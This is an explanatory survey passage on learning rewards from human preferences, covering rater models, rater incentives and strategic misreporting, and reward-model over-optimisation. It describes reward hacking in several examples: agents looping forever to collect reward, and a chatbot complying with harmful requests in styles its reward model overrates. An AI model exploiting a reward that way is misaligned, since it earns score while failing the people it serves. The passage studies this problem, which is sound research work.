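Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, coins added a dollar, and roadblocks subtracted one. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because they had taught everyone the reward function, they could calculate both statistics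 for every segment.

A model that always predicts 50% has an average loss of 0.69. Partial return reduced this to 0.62, which corresponds to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54%. Regret reduced it to 0.57, which corresponds to about 57%. Regret was the better predictor, but neither was good. Some of the loss was unavoidable because people could also answer "same". Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the segment in which the van's prospects had improved more. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites these findings as a reason not to simulate raters with partial return.

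The researchers then hid the true reward function, learned a reward function from the preferences under each model, and computed the best policy for each learned function. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving, though the policies learned with regret usually did slightly better. With between about 18 and 90 preferences, the policies learned with regret were nearly optimal more often. The comparison favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of segment pairs solely to help that model. Without that batch, the policies learned with partial return did worse than driving at random.

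### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues also proved an identifiability result. If raters judge by regret and compare every possible pair of segments as often as needed, their choices are enough to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as their own. A segment made up entirely of optimal actions has zero regret and every other segment has more, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in every situation.

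Raters who judge by partial return may never reveal which action is better on average. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to gain 11 or lose 10. The risky action is better on average, but it would be worse if the gain were 9. Raters who always pick the larger partial return will rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last in both cases, so their choices cannot distinguish the two. Raters who sometimes make mistakes reveal more, because how often they err indicates how far apart the partial returns are.

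If an analyst adds the same constant to the reward for every step, the difference in total reward between two segments of equal length stays the same, so even people's mistakes do not help to identify the constant. A reward of −1 per step until the goal therefore fits the comparisons as well as a reward of +1 per step, but an agent trained on the second will stay away from the goal to keep collecting reward.

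The theorem compares ideal raters, and judging perfectly by regret is demanding. In the gamble with a gain of 11, a rater who judges by regret must prefer the segment that lost 10 to the one that played safe. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is asked.

### When the wrong model works anyway

Many systems trained on the assumption of partial return, including chatbots, have worked well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. They asked what an analyst learns by assuming partial return when raters actually judge by regret.

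Both models add up a number for each step in a segment, then apply the logistic function to the difference between the two segments' totals. Under partial return, the number is the step's reward. Under regret, it is the step's advantage, Q(s, a) − V\*(s), which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The fitting procedure is the same, so if people judge by regret and the analyst assumes partial return, the analyst recovers approximate advantages and mistakes them for rewards.

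On the grid where every step has a reward of −1, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, because the agent wastes both that step and the one that undoes it. An agent that maximises the sum of exact advantages can get at most 0, and only by taking a best action every time. It therefore has the same optimal policies as an agent that maximises the true reward. It also learns more easily, because each step's score already reflects the step's long-term consequences. In simulations by Knox and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when it learned from the advantages than when it learned from the true rewards.

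Replacing rewards with advantages is a case of potential shaping, so the guarantee covers only the original environment. Suppose somebody builds a wall across the shortest route. An agent with the true reward loses 1 for each step it spends pushing against the wall, so it goes around. An agent with the old advantages still scores 0 for pushing towards the goal and loses 2 for each step away from it, so it does best by pushing against the wall forever.

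Even in the original environment, errors in the learned advantages can change what the agent does, because they can change the total score of a loop, a segment that ends where it began. Adding the same constant to every value doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length, so suppose training adds 1.5. A step towards the goal now scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. An agent that steps back and forth gains 1 point per lap without limit, so it never finishes. If every loop instead has a negative total, the agent will always end the task, even when it should keep going.

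Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by adding segments that continue past the end of the task, with zero reward for each step after it. This gives the learned values a reference point, and in simulations it moved the value of the best action in each situation closer to 0. They also compared agents that used the learned values as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest learned value. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change which action the second kind of agent takes. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and the totals around loops correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those.

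That is good evidence about the mechanism, though it comes from small grids and simulated raters who followed the regret model perfectly. Even with the extra segments, the learned values often arbitrarily biased agents towards ending a task or avoiding its end, and Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that partial return is safe. Developers can also avoid the mistake by not learning a reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) describes how to train a policy directly from preferences based on regret.

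### When the same mistake is severe

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which assuming partial return leads to the worst possible behaviour. The raters judge a segment by the reward in it plus the reward they expect to follow. The analyst assumes partial return and attaches a reward to each situation, rather than to each action in it. In the simplest case, where raters compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward for a situation equals its full value to the rater, up to a constant, including everything the rater expects it to lead to.

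To put numbers on their example, imagine a waiting room, a toll gate and a prize. The agent takes 100 steps on average to leave the waiting room, and gains or loses no points there. It loses 1 point for each step at the gate. The prize beyond the gate is worth 200 points and sends the agent back to the waiting room. An agent that always moves on earns almost 2 points per step. Suppose the learned reward instead gives 10 points for each step at the gate, because raters like to see the agent close to the prize. Under the learned reward, staying at the gate earns 10 points per step and moving on earns about 2, so the agent stays. Its true reward is then a loss of 1 point per step, the lowest average possible.

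An advantage compares an action with the best alternative in the same situation, so an agent gains nothing just by being in a promising situation. If an analyst instead learns values and treats them as rewards, the agent can gain this way. Whether the wrong surrogate does harm can therefore depend on what the reward function takes as its input.

### What the two readings imply for language models

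When developers train a chatbot, they usually treat each reply as one step. A segment is then one reply, and its partial return is that reply's score. They train the chatbot to give high-scoring replies without counting the scores of later turns, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. If the scores are rewards, this is an odd choice, because a clarifying question may be worth little in itself and still be the best reply if it makes the next answer much better.

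Knox and colleagues point out that the method makes more sense if raters judge by regret. The score is then an advantage, which already takes the rest of the conversation into account, so the chatbot should give the reply with the highest score. The discount factor no longer matters, and the code stays the same.

This only helps if raters think about later turns when they compare replies. The delivery experiment cannot establish that they do, since driving a van on a grid is very different from reading text. The two readings also have different implications if developers add up scores over a conversation. As in the grid, comparisons of single replies don't determine the constant added to every score, so if most replies got positive scores, a chatbot could raise its total by prolonging the conversation.

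### Raters' beliefs about the world and the AI

To judge regret correctly, a rater has to know the best the agent could have done. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. A rater who wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer a segment in which the robot heads left. An analyst who knows the left side is a dead end, and assumes the rater knows this too, will infer that the rater values something there.

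Their alternative scores a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the rater's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. The analyst fits a reward function and these estimates together. In the example, the rater's mistake affects the estimates but not the reward function. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if the rater's choices follow from one consistent picture of how the future unfolds, even a false one. Assmus and colleagues also doubt that raters know the best possible policy. They assume instead that a rater extrapolates from the behaviour on screen to how well the policy that produced it will do next.

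Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argues that raters' beliefs about what the AI can do also affect their preferences. Suppose a robot can take a short path along a cliff edge, worth 10 points, or a longer path inland, worth 6, and a fall loses 100 points. A rater who thinks the robot never slips will prefer the short path. If the robot actually falls 10% of the time, that path is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average. The right advice therefore depends on the robot's skill, even though the rater's goals stay the same.

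In a study with human raters, Dandekar found that raters' beliefs about the AI's abilities significantly affect their preferences, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. The paper also proves a limit on how much worse the trained policy can be, based on the gap between raters' beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs. In simulations, having raters assume that the AI would act optimally was often a mistake. This counts against the standard regret model as an ideal for raters, because that model compares every decision with what a perfect agent could achieve afterwards.

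A rater can also be wrong about what the AI has done. Someone may approve of a robot hand that is only in front of a ball because they think it has grasped the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what the rater believes happened and treating the feedback as a judgement of that behaviour instead of the real one. The proposal is theoretical, and it adds another assumption about the rater that the analyst has to get right.

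### Changing the rater to fit the model

All these proposals change the model to suit the person. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead used the delivery game to test whether they could get people to compare segments in the way an algorithm assumes.

In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen displayed each segment's partial return or regret, which is impossible in real use because it requires the true reward function. In another, with 10 people per group, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two statistics. In a third, they repeated this with people who learned the statistic in the delivery game and then rated a different game. In a fourth, with nine people per group, they changed only the question. Raters saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects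 better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

| Change for raters | Assumed model | Did choices fit the model better? | Did the learned reward produce better driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic on screen | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Statistic on screen | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
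| Training, then a new game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | Slightly, but not significantly | Yes |

Influencing raters usually helped, though the groups were mostly small and the researchers judged the last column by eye from graphs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that training in regret failed to carry over to the new game because it tired people. There was also less room for improvement, because raters without this training were already closer to regret than the trained group was to partial return.

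The effects of a new question can be hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider how much the van's prospects had improved, including by luck, but the wording significantly shifted choices towards regret, which measures the quality of the decision without counting luck.

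The most important failure came from training people to choose by partial return. Their choices fitted the assumed model better, but the algorithm learned a worse reward function from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return. Choices that follow partial return give little information about which actions are best.

Changing people to suit the model may be a remedy, or it may be a second substitution. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they are changing only how people express their goals. That is plausible in the delivery game, where the researchers had taught everyone the reward function. The question "Which path do you prefer?" could refer to luck or skill, and raters may well answer better once someone explains which is meant.

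Instructing raters how to compare behaviours becomes a second substitution when the instructions tell them to ignore something they care about. Raters trained to count only the rewards within a segment should prefer a car that is about to hit a wall if it earns more reward in that segment. The loss would fall because the formula would predict the raters' choices better, but developers would no longer learn about the coming crash from those choices.

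The line is also harder to draw when raters have no settled view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They accept that many simple quality judgments are sound, and worry more about contested matters such as harm or political neutrality. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. On questions like these, rewording the question may create a different preference rather than reveal an existing one more clearly.

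Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether raters give the same answers at different times and to equivalent wordings of a question. These checks would expose careless or improvised answers, but raters who had thoroughly learned to apply partial return would pass them. Developers who train their raters therefore also need people without that training to observe the finished system and say whether it behaves as they wanted.

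## What happens when raters respond to pay, effort and influence?

The models of preference described so far assume that a rater is trying to answer the question on the screen. But rating is often paid work. If a company pays a fixed amount per comparison, a rater earns more per hour by reading less. If the company checks some answers, the rater has a reason to be careful about whatever the checks cover. And a rater with strong views about what the chatbot should say has a reason to steer it. The standard training loss treats every choice as evidence about which answer is better, whatever the rater's reason.

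A made-up example shows how much this can matter. In every pair, one answer is both better and shorter. A careful rater picks the better answer 90% of the time, while a hurried rater always picks the longer one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the results into a lead for the better answer:

| Share of careful judgments | How often the better answer wins | Fitted lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 |
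| 60% | 54% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |

When fewer than about 56% of judgments are careful, the reward model scores the worse answer higher, and more data of the same kind will only increase its confidence in that ranking.

The data may also include pairs in which the better answer is longer. If 60% of judgments are careful, the better answer wins 94% of these pairs. A reward model can fit both kinds of pair exactly by giving about 1.46 points for being better and 1.30 points for being longer. Researchers therefore can't tell from the loss that the 1.30 points come from hurried raters rather than from a preference for long answers.

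The damage depends on what hurried raters do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a careless rater flips a coin. In the example above, if half the judgments were careful, the better answer would still win 70% of the time and have a lead of 0.85. Coin flips shrink the lead but never reverse it, so this is the mildest kind of carelessness.

### Checking raters' work

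Companies can't easily tell which raters are careful, because two careful raters may prefer different answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore propose checking whether each rater's choices are consistent with one another, but a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass this check.

Another method is to mix in "golden questions" whose answers the company already knows, and pay a bonus to raters who get them right. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, each picked the safer answer in nine pairs. Two pairs were golden questions, and a bonus worth half the base pay depended on them. When the golden questions looked like all the others, people who passed got 92.2% of the remaining pairs right, against 81.1% for people who failed. When the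 golden questions openly stated which answer to pick, the gap was smaller, at 90.3% against 83.3%. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment shows that golden questions help identify careless raters, but not that the bonus made anyone more careful.

To get realistic golden questions, the researchers chose the pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident. This could backfire if hurried raters had helped train that model. In the made-up example, the reward model assigns the better answer a 94% probability when it is longer but only 54% when it is shorter, so the pairs with the highest confidence are the ones a hurried rater gets right. A company worried about length would need golden questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

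### How people respond to bonuses, time and AI tools

In experiments, bonuses for accuracy have had small effects. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people on Prolific to check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot. Some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. On the 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about, people working alone were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but this is weak evidence because the result is only just significant (p = 0.049) and is one of several comparisons. The researchers also paid everyone by the hour and told them to value quality over quantity, which left little reason to hurry.

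Participants in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had a reason to hurry because they received a fixed fee of £1.95 for checking ten tables. The 2,784 participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, though the researchers had actually written the suggestions, including the errors. A randomly chosen half could also win £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%, but this had no meaningful effect. The prize averaged only 7.5 pence per eligible participant. Ability also limited what a bonus could achieve, because people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

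Making the work harder had a clearer effect. Beck and colleagues required some people to type the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's suggestion. These people rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors than people who only had to mark a suggestion as wrong. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. A company that measured only accuracy could miss this shift towards agreeing with the AI.

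Small payments for each correct answer may work slightly better than a prize. In two pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), which tested people answering questions alone and with a chatbot, average accuracy was higher with a $0.10 bonus per correct answer than with a prize in 19 of 27 comparisons.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with enough time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources. Among those with enough time, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for people without one.

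Whether AI tools help seems to depend on what they show. Jain and colleagues found that people who saw search results and relevant quotations were right 73.3% of the time, versus 67.3% for people working alone. When the tool also showed its reasoning and a verdict, people did significantly worse than those working alone on the sentences the tool got wrong, and the bonus did not fix this. In the emissions experiment, people with a favourable view of AI missed more errors.

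Some raters may also use language models to do their work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. That figure covers writing text, not comparing answers, but if raters also used language models to make comparisons, the reward model would partly be learning another AI's preferences.

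All of these experiments used short tasks, mostly with known answers. Someone paid per pair to compare chatbot answers all day has more to gain from hurrying, and their work would be harder for a company to check.

### Why better AI assistance weakens the incentive to check

The more often an AI assistant is right, the less a rater gains by checking it. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) work out how this affects the cost of careful work. In their model, an AI suggests an answer that is wrong with probability p. The rater chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, and more effort makes them more likely to catch an error.

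Suppose the chance of catching an error equals e, effort costs the rater e²/2, and the company pays R for each correct answer. The rater then maximises

R × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2

The rater's best choice of effort is e = R × p, where R is the pay per correct answer and p is the probability that the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the company can get an effort of 0.8 by paying 4 per correct answer. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the company has to pay 80 for the same effort, because checking affects the rater's pay on only one task in a hundred.

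Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises by a fixed amount per correct answer, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Other payment rules may be cheaper, but the cost of any rule that rewards only accuracy grows without limit as p approaches zero. For raters who care only about their average pay, that cost grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. The result covers spot checks on ordinary tasks and bonuses for agreeing with other raters.

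Their solution is for the company to plant errors by replacing the AI's suggestion with one it knows is wrong on a small random share of tasks, and to pay a bonus to raters who correct them. If 10% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 8, the rater's optimal effort is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, however accurate the AI is. The company pays an average bonus of only 0.64 per task.

The scheme fails if raters can recognise the planted errors, since they would then have no reason to check anything else. To prevent this, Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has actually made. Partial recognition does less harm. If a rater thinks an ordinary task has an 8% chance of containing a planted error, instead of 10%, their effort falls from 0.8 to 0.64.

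Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated raters. In one test, they estimated public approval of political messages after the 2020 US election from a limited number of labels. Their method, which also selected which people's answers to label, matched the precision of the alternatives for about 80% less money.

They then repeated the test with a wrong model of the rater. The company planned its payments as before, but the simulated raters put in only 25% to 75% of the expected effort. The method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. This was a fairly easy test, because the raters' effort still rose in exact proportion to the expected bonus. It did not include raters who trust the AI too much or lack the knowledge to spot its mistakes.

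The scheme therefore also relies on a convenient model of the person, as a rational worker who knows the AI's error rate and weighs the bonus against the effort. The emissions experiment gives this model mixed support. People checked less when rejecting a suggestion took more work, but a bonus hardly affected them. Seeing three correct suggestions at the start didn't make them less vigilant afterwards either, although three is too few to show anyone that an AI is reliable.

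A wrong model of effort can also bias the results. The method scales up raters' corrections to make up for the errors they miss. Suppose the AI estimates approval at 40% when the truth is 50%, and the company assumes that raters catch 80% of errors when they really catch 40%. The corrected estimate will be 45%. The company can avoid this by planting errors and measuring the share its raters catch. But many comparisons of chatbot answers have no agreed right answer, so the company cannot plant a clear error in them.

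### Raters who want to influence the result

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who care how the trained system behaves. Each rater puts a weight on every feature of an answer, and the developer wants to maximise the raters' average satisfaction. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can expect a better result by answering as though they had different weights, whatever the other raters do.

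Their simplest example has two raters and two features, which we can call brevity and sources. Anna cares only about brevity and Ben only about sources. Style A scores 0.5 on both features, while style B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on sources. If both raters are honest, style A wins with a total of 1 to style B's 0.75, and Anna gets 0.5. If Anna pretends to dislike sources as much as she likes brevity, style A appears to be worth nothing to her. Its total drops to 0.5, so style B wins, which gives Anna 0.75 and Ben nothing.

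In the worst case, one rater can destroy almost all the value of the system. Suppose ten raters each put a weight of 0.1 on accuracy, and the largest weight allowed is 1. One policy scores 10 on accuracy, so it is worth 10 to them in total. Another scores zero on accuracy, slightly above zero on humour and just above 10 on headings, which nobody cares about. If an eleventh rater, who likes only humour, claims a weight of 1 on headings, the system chooses the second policy. This example depends on ten people who care only weakly and one who can claim ten times the weight that each of them reports.

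Raters can exaggerate like this without stating any weights, just by choosing more consistently, because more consistent choices imply a stronger preference under the Bradley-Terry formula. The paper defines honest raters as those whose choices follow the formula's probabilities, so a sincere person who always picks the answer they like slightly better would count as exaggerating.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can do k times worse than the best policy. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between only two fixed options. If the rule follows one of ten raters, it may choose an option that only this rater likes over one that all ten like almost as much.

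One proposed method is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. Using medians limits the effect of exaggeration. If three raters have weights of −1, 1 and 2, the median is 1, and it stays at 1 if the last rater claims 200. The limit on what a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it.

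The method avoids the earlier impossibility result by assuming that a policy can adjust every feature independently, which rules out trade-offs like the one between brevity and sources. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If three raters give a feature weights of −10, 1 and 1, the median is 1, although the average is about −2.7. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this problem shrinks as more raters join, because the median approaches the average. That is true if weights are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority consistently cares much more than everyone else. Adding raters also increases the other part of the error bound, which comes from estimating their weights, unless each rater makes many more comparisons.

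Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what strategic raters could gain, but they do not test whether real people behave this way. A paid rater who will never use the chatbot has little reason to misreport, while someone whose employer sells a product that the chatbot might recommend has more reason. Developers could compare the weights of raters with and without such a stake, but a difference would not prove that anyone had misreported, because people with a stake may sincerely disagree with everyone else.

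## Does a reward model that passes its tests lead to behaviour people want?

Suppose a company has trained a reward model on its raters' comparisons and wants to know whether a chatbot trained to score well on it will behave as people want. The direct way to find out is to train the chatbot and ask people about its answers, but this is slow and expensive. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid $242 each time people evaluated one model on 805 instructions.

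Developers therefore often rely on two cheaper tests. The first measures the reward model's error on held-out comparisons, which are human judgments set aside before training. The second replaces the people who would judge the chatbot with a simulated rater, usually a language model or a larger reward model.

### A small error in the wrong place

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in two ways. Answer A is worth 1 point to people and answer B is worth nothing. B makes up only 0.1% of the answers in the data. The reward model correctly scores A at 1 but scores B at 2.

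The average error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 points, which looks excellent. Held-out comparisons would hardly reveal the problem either. If developers pair answers at random, about one pair in 500 contains both A and B, so getting all of these pairs wrong lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Yet a chatbot that maximises the score will always answer B, the worst possible answer.

The training itself causes a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations in the data and those that come up later. B was rare when the developers measured the error, but it is now the only answer the chatbot gives, so the average error on its answers is 2 points.

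Developers usually try to limit such shifts with a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. The penalty is a chosen weight times the KL divergence between the new chatbot's answers and the original's. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the formula for the policy that best balances score against penalty:

P(answer) ∝ original probability × exp(score / penalty weight)

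With a weight of 0.1, the odds of B over A are (0.001 / 0.999) × exp(10), or about 22 to 1, so the chatbot answers B about 96% of the time. With a weight of 0.2, the exponential falls to exp(5) and the chatbot answers B about 13% of the time. That is still worse than before training, when it answered B 0.1% of the time.

Always answering B produces a KL divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 points, less than the extra point the reward model gives B. At 0.2, the penalty is 1.38 points, more than B's extra point. If B were a thousand times rarer, it would contribute a thousandth as much to the average error, but the penalty for always choosing it would only double. As a wrongly scored answer becomes rarer, its effect on the test result therefore shrinks much faster than the penalty for always choosing it grows.

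### What low error can guarantee

A reward model can have low error on the data while the policy trained on it has high regret, meaning that the policy earns much less true reward than the best policy would. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

They prove that a low enough error does guarantee low regret, provided the data include every action in every situation. In the example, the reward model has to overrate B by a full point before a maximiser will prefer it, so any average error below 0.001 is safe. In a post about the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a general condition. Measured as a fraction of the range of possible rewards, the average error has to be below

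((1 − γ) / √2) × (range of total reward / range of reward per step) × p × L

Here γ is the discount factor, p is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action in the data, and L is the regret developers will accept, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Everything before p comes to at most 0.71. If the rarest combination makes up one millionth of the data and L is 0.1, the average error has to be below about 0.00000007. This general guarantee could be improved by at most a factor of √2.

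In practice, developers can't reach such a low error, so they settle for a fixed target such as 1%. Fluri and colleagues show that many realistic datasets are unsafe with a fixed target. If a bad policy's behaviour makes up less than 1% of the data, a reward model can badly overrate all of it and still meet the target. If 100 bad policies have no behaviour in common, no dataset is safe, because the behaviour of at least one must make up 1% of the data or less.

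Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests. It could instead comply with them in a huge number of styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data cannot contain much of every style, so the reward model may overrate one of them without a noticeable rise in its error. The paper proves a similar result for training with a KL penalty when, for every request, there is some bad answer that the original chatbot is sufficiently unlikely to give.

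These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model with a low error exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Fluri accepts that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real failures the mismatch explains.

Some evidence suggests that held-out error is informative in ordinary cases. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained reward models of different sizes on different amounts of data and found weak evidence that those with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation. Developers can reasonably use the loss to choose between similar reward models, but a low loss doesn't show that the chosen model is safe to maximise.

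A reward model can be flawed even when the agent trained alongside it behaves well. Researchers often train the two together and judge the reward model by the agent's final performance. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used finished reward models to train new agents from scratch, and found that the new agents can perform poorly. The first agent may never have tried the behaviour that the final reward model overrates, while a new agent learns from a different starting point and may find it. McKinney and colleagues recommend retraining agents this way as a routine test.

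### Why true reward can rise and then fall

When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In machine learning, over-optimisation means raising a score so far that what it was meant to measure gets worse.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised chatbot has become better at earning a high score, even on new questions, but its higher scores no longer mean that users are more satisfied. Testing it on new questions with the same reward model will therefore not expose the problem.

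In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why increasing a reward model's score can first raise the true reward and then lower it. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a shape with flat walls. True reward increases steadily in one direction across this shape, and the reward model's score increases steadily in another. If the angle between these directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the direction of the score also increases the true reward at first. But once the policy reaches a wall, it can increase the score further only by moving along the wall, which may lower the true reward.

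A simplified version has two quantities, accuracy and length. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point per unit of each, while people gain 1 point per unit of accuracy and lose 0.2 points per unit of length. Training increases both at the same rate until accuracy reaches its maximum of 1. Length is then also 1, so the answers are worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to people. After that, only longer answers can raise the score, and at length 3 they are worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to people.

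Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop. If developers know that the angle between the two directions is at most θ, they should stop as soon as

gain in score per unit of distance < sin(θ) × steepest possible gain

In the example, the steepest possible gain is √2, or 1.41, and the angle is about 56 degrees, so the threshold is about 1.18. The score rises by 1.41 per unit of distance until accuracy reaches its maximum, and by 1 per unit after that. The rule therefore stops training exactly when accuracy reaches its maximum.

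The researchers tested this in small simulated worlds, with randomly chosen true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the world. It loses this much because it protects against every possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, when only one of them is real. If developers underestimate θ, the guarantee no longer holds. To estimate θ, they need the kind of independent measure of what people want that they were using the proxy to avoid.

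### A large reward model in the role of the human

Researchers would need people to judge a real chatbot's answers at many stages of training to find out where the peak lies. Gao and colleagues simulated the human judge instead, using an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which they called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models to score highly on the smaller reward models. Because the gold model could score any answer without human help, they could track the "true" reward throughout.

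They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

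The number α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of about 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, even though the small reward model scores the chosen answers higher than before.

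Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Random error alone would not produce these curves. Suppose the small reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise of the same variance, and both follow a bell curve. An answer that scores 4 points above the mean is then, on average, only 2 points above it in true score, because half of its lead is noise. Choosing higher-scoring answers would still raise the true score on average, but by less than the reward model's scores suggest. The gold score can fall only if the errors have some other pattern. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any in the training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the data, so the reward model keeps favouring length far beyond the point where it helps.

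Larger reward models and more data both reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't improve the gold score a model reached at a given distance from the original.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model. In the example with answers A and B, a chatbot trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 soon gives B most of the time, so raters comparing its new answers would quickly expose the error. Gao and colleagues estimate that if developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score rises by β × d × ln k. They derived this from the fitted curve under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

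The method is still in use. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and asked how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their theory predicts that

largest gain in gold score ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and the KL divergence allowed)

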